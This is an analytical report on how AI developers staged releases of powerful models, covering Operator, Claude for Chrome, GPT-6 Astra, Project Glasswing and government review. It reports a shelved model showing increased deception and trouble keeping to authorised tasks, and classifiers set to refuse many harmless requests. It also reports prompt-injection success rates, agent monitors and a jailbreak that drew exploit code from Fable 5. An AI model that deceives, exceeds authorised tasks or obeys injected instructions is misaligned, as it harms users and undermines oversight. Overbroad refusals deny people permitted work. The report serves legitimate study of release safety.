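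Ten days before deep research, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could click and type in a web browser, as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. The company said it wanted to learn from their use before extending access. One danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for an agent to follow. In 31 test scenarios, OpenAI's safeguards reduced the model's susceptibility to these attacks from 62% to 23%. OpenAI then added a separate monitor to catch attacks.

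Plus subscribers waited until July, when OpenAI built Operator's abilities into a new product called ChatGPT agent. Nearly six months is long enough to learn from users and fix faults. Starting with subscribers who pay $200 a month is harder to justify on safety grounds, since they are as likely as anyone else to open a malicious web page.

Anthropic ran the most careful of these launches. On 26 August it began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which costs $100 or $200 a month. They tested Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude act in the user's browser. Others could join a waiting list. Anthropic said internal tests could not reproduce everything people do online or every attack they encounter there. It published results from 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On four kinds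 of attack specific to browsers, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero.

Anthropic had good reason to begin with a thousand people, since about one attack in nine succeeded. On 24 November it opened the extension to all Max subscribers and released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. It reported that attacks on the model in a browser succeeded about 1% of the time, but the test was different and tougher, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Subscribers on the other paid plans got the extension on 18 December. Developers seldom publish a new safety figure between stages, and outsiders could use this one to help judge whether the second stage was justified.

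The Chrome pilot also shows that the number of users can matter more than the price they pay. Anthropic limited the pilot to 1,000 users. Choosing 1,000 volunteers from its free users would have exposed no more people to attack, although they might have used the extension less.

Some head starts were too short for the company to learn much from early users or make the wider launch much safer. Blockchain.News' *GPT-5.2 Instant, Thinking, and Pro Release* (2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 to its main paid plans on 11 December and said users of the free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, would get it the next day. A one-day gap might let engineers notice a crash or avoid a rush of traffic, but it would leave them little time to collect complaints, work out what caused them and change the model.

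### GPT-6 Astra, day by day

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to several groups in turn over less than a week. The first organisations to get access included customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's scheme for cyber defenders.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 3 September | A limited set of organisations |
| 4 September | Business customers and Pro subscribers at $100 or $200 a month, and within hours the first Plus subscribers at $20 |
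| By 7 September | All Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, in the tools Work and Codex, and API customers |
| 8 October | No new group: free and Go users began to receive GPT-6 Luna, a lighter model |
| Early December | Still no free or Go users |

On launch day, OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* to give the model to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users over the following days. Gulf News reported in *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* that free users and those on the cheapest paid plan would not get it.

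Pro subscribers were used to getting new models on the first day. When a group of companies got GPT-6 Astra before them, the subscribers filled the replies to OpenAI employees' posts with complaints, according to Free Press Journal. Within hours, Altman apologised for a "messy rollout", as The Verge's *Sam Altman apologizes for 'messy' GPT-6 Astra rollout* put it. He hoped people could use Astra over the weekend but would not promise it.

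Business and Pro customers got Astra before Plus customers, as Hall noted they had with other new models. The gap was short: *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus'a geliyor* (Küstür, 2026) reports that Plus accounts began to receive Astra within hours on 4 September. On the same day, GitHub (2026) offered Astra to customers on the higher plans of its coding assistant, Copilot, and charged them by use at the model provider's list price. So a programmer still waiting for Astra in ChatGPT could have bought access through GitHub.

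OpenAI compensated its subscribers with extra usage. Its plans limit how much work people can do in a five-hour window, a week or both. A reset restores the allowance, but it does not refund money or permanently raise the limit. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* explains that eligible Plus, Pro and Business subscribers received one reset on 3 September and another on 4 September, both of which they could save for later, and that an automatic reset followed on 7 September.

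Plus subscribers also got less than many of them expected. They could use Astra in Work, an agent for longer jobs, and in Codex, but not in the ordinary chat window, where OpenAI offered it only to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, under the name GPT-6 Pro. *Clarification Needed*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, complained that the announcement had promised the model to all Plus users without mentioning the restriction. OpenAI's help page still described the same arrangement in December.

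GPT-6 reached free users' chats about five weeks after the Astra launch. On 7 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users would get the Sol version of GPT-6 in the Chat tab that day, and that free and Go users would get Luna from the next day. Free users then had a version of GPT-6, but not the model OpenAI had launched in September.

### Which reasons explain the Astra launch?

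Worry about harm explains the first step of the release and the delay before it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking abilities, and that the company had already slowed the release to add safety testing. 9to5Mac attributed the slow rollout to that rating.

Concern about cybersecurity misuse does not explain why Pro subscribers, who paid $200, got access before Plus subscribers, who paid $20. OpenAI made the version for both groups refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, and neither group had to prove their identity or purpose. If those refusals were enough protection for a release to Pro subscribers, OpenAI could have included Plus subscribers at the same time.

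Capacity better explains the order of the paid plans. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that a limited start would let the company add computing power, because Astra was "a very large model". The usage limits fit this account. OpenAI estimates that in five hours a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to Astra from their own computer, or about 70 times as many to GPT-6 Luna (350 to 3,000). This ratio reflects how OpenAI chooses to count usage, which may differ from what the models cost to run, but it suggests why the company would offer free users the lighter model.

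OpenAI also refused to sell early access. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* quotes its help pages: "Buying credits does not provide early access during rollout." If OpenAI had been interested only in quick revenue, it would have let people buy access with credits. The computing shortage had probably eased by 7 September, since OpenAI refreshed everyone's allowance at once, which would have been unwise if its computers were still overloaded.

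Revenue explains more of what has happened since. Pro subscribers paying $100 a month could send 50 messages a week to Astra in the chat window, while those paying $200 could send 200. If OpenAI were only passing on the cost of scarce computing, paying twice as much would buy roughly twice as many messages rather than four times as many. The lower price per message looks designed to persuade people to buy the larger plan, though the plans also include other things.

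On 29 September OpenAI introduced a $500 plan with access to Ultrafast, a quicker version of Astra. Ultrafast uses up the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate, so it evidently needs a lot of computing capacity or commands a high price. But subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans could not buy access with credits. If OpenAI had only been short of computers, it could have charged them by use, as it did some large organisations.

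A month later OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on the $100 and $500 plans. The extra usage went to people who already had Astra, while free users still had no access to it. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said got better results on demanding tasks while producing less text, so customers could do more within their limits. These changes suggest that OpenAI uses the differences between its plans to sell the more expensive ones.

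Giving generous limits to top subscribers doesn't prove that OpenAI has enough capacity to serve free users too. It could have enough for the subscribers but far too little for free users, because there are so many more of them. Suppose OpenAI has 500,000 subscribers on its most expensive plans and 500 million free users. Giving each of those subscribers 100 more messages a week would add 50 million messages, while giving each free user just one more would add 500 million.

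OpenAI has announced no plan to offer Astra to free users, or to Plus subscribers in the chat window, so free users are not simply in a later stage of the release. When a company has no plan to lift a restriction, it has created a more expensive product, which is ordinary but shouldn't be credited as a safety measure.

Feedback is the weakest explanation for the order in which OpenAI gave its plans access, because the company chose subscribers by plan and moved from Pro to Plus within hours. It is a more convincing reason for some of the products OpenAI later built on Astra. In late September the company introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, to adult Pro and Business Premium users. For the first month it did not count their use against the plans' allowances, and it said it would settle the terms afterwards. This makes sense for a developer that wants to see how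 people use an agent when they aren't worried about running out, and what that use costs. A developer that mainly wanted to save computing power would not do this with its largest model.

OpenAI has continued to start with Pro subscribers. In November it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for purchases its user has approved. It went first to Pro subscribers in the United States aged 18 or older, according to OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026). The conditions on age, country and payment card, and the requirement that users approve each purchase, are meant to address particular problems with handling money. Requiring a Pro subscription makes the first group smaller but does little else to make payments safe.

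### Does a high price select the right people?

The main objection to starting with top-tier subscribers is that a high price limits access to people who can afford it, whether or not they are skilled or well-intentioned. A company that calls such a launch an expert trial or a safety measure may be overstating what it can achieve.

People who spend their own money on a $200-a-month plan plausibly do so, usually, because they use the product a lot, which is probably why expensive plans contain many power users. Price is a weaker sign of heavy use when an employer pays, and selecting by price misses skilled people on cheap or free plans. A developer doesn't need to rely on price, because it can already see who uses its product heavily and for what, and could invite those people directly. Claude Code filtered users by difficulty, since a tool made for programmers puts off most people who cannot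 program. Difficulty selects for skill better than price does, although some people who could not program still used Claude Code.

Another reply is that charging for access makes abuse more expensive and easier to trace. This helps against people who need many accounts. A spammer with 500 accounts at $200 a month each would pay $100,000 a month, and the developer could still close them all. But charging does little to deter someone who needs only one account to plan a serious attack, and stolen cards weaken it further. Price can discourage bulk abuse of an ordinary model, but it is no reason to trust subscribers with a dangerous ability.

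Starting with an expensive plan also limits the damage from misuse because fewer people have access, and this may be the best safety argument for doing so. If one user in 10,000 would misuse a model, a launch to 10 million people would include about 1,000 such users, and a launch to 100,000 people about 10. But a lottery that picked 100,000 people from among all users would achieve the same reduction, and would give the developer a more varied group to learn from.

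When capacity is short, somebody has to wait. Charging for early access, unlike a lottery, brings in money to build more capacity, and for many launches that may be the most honest defence of the practice. Charging also directs the model to people who expect to get a lot out of it. But people's willingness to pay depends on their wealth as well as their need, so a law firm can outbid a school for the same hour of computing even if the school would put it to better use.

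Developers can correct for this by choosing some users for the work they do. In October OpenAI invited US university laboratories to apply for up to 30 free ChatGPT seats for up to a year, for life sciences research. GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for that field, required separate approval. OpenAI thus considered the ability to pay, the value of the work and the right to use a sensitive model separately, whereas a launch to top-tier subscribers treats them as one.

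## When do developers keep a model from the public and give it to selected organisations?

Developers limit a model to selected organisations when it has an ability that could cause serious harm and the people best placed to prevent that harm need the same ability. The main example so far is computer security. People have to find a flaw in a program before they can repair or exploit it, so a model that is good at finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

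### Why a head start might help defenders

Releasing such a model to everyone on the same day would favour attackers, who need only one flaw that works. Defenders have to find all the serious flaws, write a patch (a correction to the program) for each, and get people to install it, which can take months. Giving defenders the model first gives them time to do some of this before attackers can start.

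Defenders' head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model, which they might steal, buy from a rival company or download. If a developer withholds its model for 12 months but criminals can get an equal one elsewhere after five, defenders have a five-month lead. For the remaining seven months, withholding the model keeps it from honest users and provides little protection.

The value of the lead also depends on how fast defenders can patch flaws. If they know of 10,000 serious flaws and can patch 200 a week, a lead of 22 weeks lets them patch 4,400. Doubling the patching rate would help as much as doubling the lead. A narrow launch to defenders is therefore most useful when the model is far ahead of its rivals and the defenders have enough people to patch the flaws it finds.

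### Project Glasswing

Anthropic relied on this reasoning on 7 April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not take care with them.

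The launch group consisted of Anthropic and eleven other organisations: four big technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered all of them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. It also donated $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

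Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model's security skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently. Keeping it from attackers therefore meant keeping it from everyone who wanted it for other purposes, and the same problem was likely to recur with each stronger general model.

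For that reason Anthropic presented the restriction as temporary. It wanted to give all its users models of this strength once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky model from its Opus line, so that flaws in them would do less damage.

### What defenders found and what they repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

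Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it published figures for each stage of the work.

| Flaws rated high or critical in open-source projects, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own count | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and correctly rated high or critical | 1,094 |
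| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

When the model reported a flaw, it was right about nine times in ten that the flaw existed, but it often overrated the severity. The 530 reports include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers had asked to receive them immediately.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects, and the maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. They had patched 14% of the serious ones. Both figures come from early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought it was missing some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. But it also conceded that it was adding to the work of maintainers who were already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic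 to send reports more slowly.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, they patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. They could do this without the strongest model because they had staff who knew the code and had the authority to change it. Many open-source projects lack such staff.

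### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

In June the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack as separate abilities, and reached a different conclusion about each.

The gain in exploiting flaws was large. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this ability, into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Comparisons that found no difference between the two often used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

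The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and they might have found many of the same flaws by spending that much on an older model. The startup AISLE claimed that even small models with public weights could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

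In the test on curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the project's earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws mattered. Both improvements are useful when people's time is scarce.

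These findings are stronger evidence for withholding the model than for defenders needing it. A public release would have given attackers a much better way to turn flaws into attacks. Defenders could probably have found many of the flaws with models they could already buy, if somebody had paid for the computing. Much of Glasswing's benefit may therefore have come from money and coordination.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos by application

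On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Many of these organisations work in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now good enough.

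Anthropic closed the gap partly by accepting imprecise safeguards. It had said it was difficult to make them both strong and precise, and for Fable 5 it prioritised strength. It set the classifiers to err on the side of caution and passed most questions about biology and chemistry, including many harmless ones, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 with these classifiers made no progress on offensive hacking tasks, but the tests did not include attempts to bypass the classifiers.

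Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the defenders who used the model under the name Claude Mythos 5. It planned to give biomedical researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place, so a user vetted in one field can still face the ordinary safeguards in another.

The pairing let the public use the model for everything except the sensitive fields, but it also let anyone with an account try to get past Fable 5's classifiers. Misusing Mythos Preview had required access through one of a few dozen organisations. A federal directive later took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. When they returned on 1 July, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind the directive in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

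Anthropic then began to make its restrictions less blunt. By 7 August it had cut the number of blocks on biology by about 85%, though it still barred fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Two weeks later it offered business customers the use of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skill without direct access to the model. Anthropic reasoned that most of the risk comes from letting people give the model their own instructions (Anthropic, 2026, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they could not ask it to write an attack.

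An attacker who has somebody else's code can still use a list of its flaws, so the safety of this arrangement depends partly on checking that customers own the code they scan. But the arrangement removes the riskiest step and can reach many more defenders than direct access can.

Anthropic released version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, with Mythos still open only to approved applicants. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, less than a third of the April price of Mythos Preview. Approved users pay no more per token than the public does, so Anthropic is unlikely to be restricting Mythos in order to charge them extra.

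### Tiers of trust at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI initially gave access to a wider group than Anthropic did. In April it added tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme that gives vetted users a model with fewer refusals for security work. Users who passed stricter identity checks got access to more powerful capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's launch to about 40 organisations.

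By May OpenAI offered three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a demonstration attack. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote one for testing in a controlled setting but would not help use it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to a small set of specialised defenders, did help with that. OpenAI had trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable. The levels therefore differed mostly in their safeguards, as Fable and Mythos do.

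The scheme later became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced security work, followed by users in a tier called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refuses more requests. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

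By late November 2026 the two companies' arrangements looked like this:

| Who can get it | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | Fable 5.2, with full safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, with standard safeguards |
| Vetted individuals and organisations | Defense Access: Mythos 5.2 for work such as responding to attacks and checking flaws | Daybreak Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
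| Vetted organisations only | Red Team Access: authorised test attacks, for up to 75 users | Daybreak Red: fewer refusals on GPT-6 and 6.2 Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Organisations that pass a further review | Specialized Access: tests on systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic started with a smaller group than OpenAI but is now more open to individuals. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a passport can apply for Mythos through Defense Access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target of two days for a decision. OpenAI does not take individual applications for Daybreak Red, and Daybreak Blue alone leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place. Some Blue users can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, but only inside an organisation that has approval for Red. This exception does not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's lower tier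 of vetting therefore unlocks less on its strongest models than on weaker ones, which is sensible if a wrongly approved user could do more harm with a more capable model.

The checks become more demanding at each level. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for staff background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and evidence of competence such as professional certificates or published research. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

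### Objections to choosing the first users

**Favouritism.** Giving some companies a powerful model first can give them an advantage over their competitors. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks got Mythos Preview, while their smaller rivals did not. Amazon, another launch partner, was a large investor in Anthropic. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

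Anthropic can reply that it picked organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also included Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. These points justify starting with large companies, but they don't explain why one security firm should get access before another of the same size.

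A 2021 proposal would have had a neutral board, instead of the developer, choose the early users. The board would have less reason to favour an investor or a big customer. But it would need people who understand the model and can check a security firm's credentials within days, because a slow decision would use up the head start that early access gives users. The board might do better to write the criteria and hear appeals, while the developer decides on applications. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might in time take over large security projects like Glasswing, though it did not offer to give up control of access.

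Developers publish some of their criteria for granting access, but these still leave room for judgement. A small testing firm without the usual credentials can now qualify for Red Team Access if it has been in business for a year, employs at least two certified testers, describes its services publicly and can document recent work. Other criteria are less specific. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists as factors an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An organisation that Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but the new application also goes to Anthropic.

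**Defenders without access.** Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most one in a thousand of those who will need such tools. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that the expansion gave access to NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

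If Microsoft uses Mythos to repair Windows, a hospital can benefit without having access to the model, as long as it installs the update. This is a good argument for starting with the makers of widely used software, but that approach doesn't help with programs that an organisation wrote for itself, or with old equipment whose maker no longer issues patches. The scanning tool of August and the Defense Access tier of October were meant to address this gap, four and six months after the first partners were announced. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Because patches had fallen so far behind reports, help with repairs may be more useful to volunteers than access to another model that finds flaws.

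Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI caught up sooner. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after Glasswing began and scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Mythos Preview had led that test in May. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from newer flaws, on which Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

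OpenAI limited Astra's hacking skills too, so attackers did not get an equal model that September. The danger is greater with open weights, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards, and one careless developer can end the head start for everybody. That limits how long a narrow launch can be useful, but a few months are still worth having. An average serious patch takes two weeks, so a five-month lead is about ten times as long as one repair takes, though the number of repairs waiting is a larger problem.

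Calling a model "too dangerous to release" is excellent marketing, and outsiders could not test the claim. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained of this and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic withheld the details that would let others check.

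Developers have good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a text, for its descriptions of many such flaws. When it later releases a full description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the description in April. That will prove that the flaws were real and when Anthropic knew of them, but it will not show how much human help the model had.

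Independent evidence supports part of Anthropic's claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model was a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The software developer Simon Willison agreed that such warnings build buzz but thought the caution was justified, and pointed to maintainers who had seen a sudden rise in good AI-written reports (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Epoch AI later reached a conclusion close to Schneier's doubt about finding flaws. The launch was good publicity, but it was also a reasonable precaution, whatever Anthropic's motives.

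### When choosing the users is not enough

Vetting guards against people who would misuse a model, but it helps much less if the model acts in ways its user never authorised, because that can happen to an honest user too. OpenAI treated these as separate dangers when it prepared Astra for release. It trained the model to stay within its instructions and added monitors that can stop a task if the model's reasoning or actions look unauthorised.

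OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it in late September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described the problems as more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Launching the model to security firms would have been a poor response, since they would have been using an unreliable model on the most sensitive systems. OpenAI did release two other 6.1 models, Sol and Terra, and in November it went on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

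On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The company's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers now had to slow down enough to be safe. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to make sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

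The pause puts Anthropic roughly where it was in April, when it had a model it would not sell to the public until the filters were better. The pause covers only general release, so it would not by itself prevent another launch to vetted defenders. Customers keep the models they already have, including Fable 5.2.

Amodei announced a second delay in the same essay, and some headlines conflated it with the first delay. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. Unlike a release pause, which only limits who can use a finished model, a training delay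 postpones when a more dangerous model exists, even inside the company.

Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, at a time when many people in AI safety were criticising the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei said he could extend the training delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

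## How did the US government come to influence who gets a model first?

In early 2025, Donald Trump's administration scrapped a rule that made AI companies submit safety test results to the government, because it thought the rule too burdensome. In June 2026 it changed course. Within four weeks it invited developers to show it their strongest models early, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use, and asked OpenAI to limit a launch to customers the government had approved.

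### The June executive order

Officials had grown worried about AI and hacking since April, when Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency would designate any model above the threshold a "covered frontier model".

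The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

The order places those 30 days before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often placed them before the public release. The order assumes that the government gets a model first, then selected organisations, then everyone else. A review could therefore delay even a narrow launch. A draft that the administration rejected in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

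The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, but it doesn't stop officials from using any powers they have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those laws.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. On 12 June, the US government sent it a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. The rule applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security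 concern.

The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code demonstrating the same exploit.

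Anthropic did not deny that the safeguards had failed to block these requests. It had set its classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, the Amazon technique got requests within this margin past the classifiers but did not give access to the hacking skills that set the model apart.

The models came back in two steps. On 26 June a second letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the letter did not mention any change to the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus returned before Fable 5, which suggests that officials trusted a known list of users more than they trusted the safeguards.

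The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 at first returned only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

The new classifier Anthropic trained to block the Amazon technique also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a shared, voluntary industry standard. It did not describe these promises as conditions for lifting the controls, and some of them continued older work. In a brief public explanation, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

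### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

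OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of Sol, the strongest version, and of the cheaper Terra and Luna. About 20 customers got access, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), and OpenAI did not name them. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company proposed names and the government gave feedback on them.

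OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single AI chip to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI rated Sol below its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

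More testing followed between 26 June and the public launch on 9 July:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, evaluated the model. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions.
- Human testers planned two more weeks of attempts to break the safeguards.
- OpenAI used the partners' everyday work to see how often the safeguards blocked or delayed legitimate requests.

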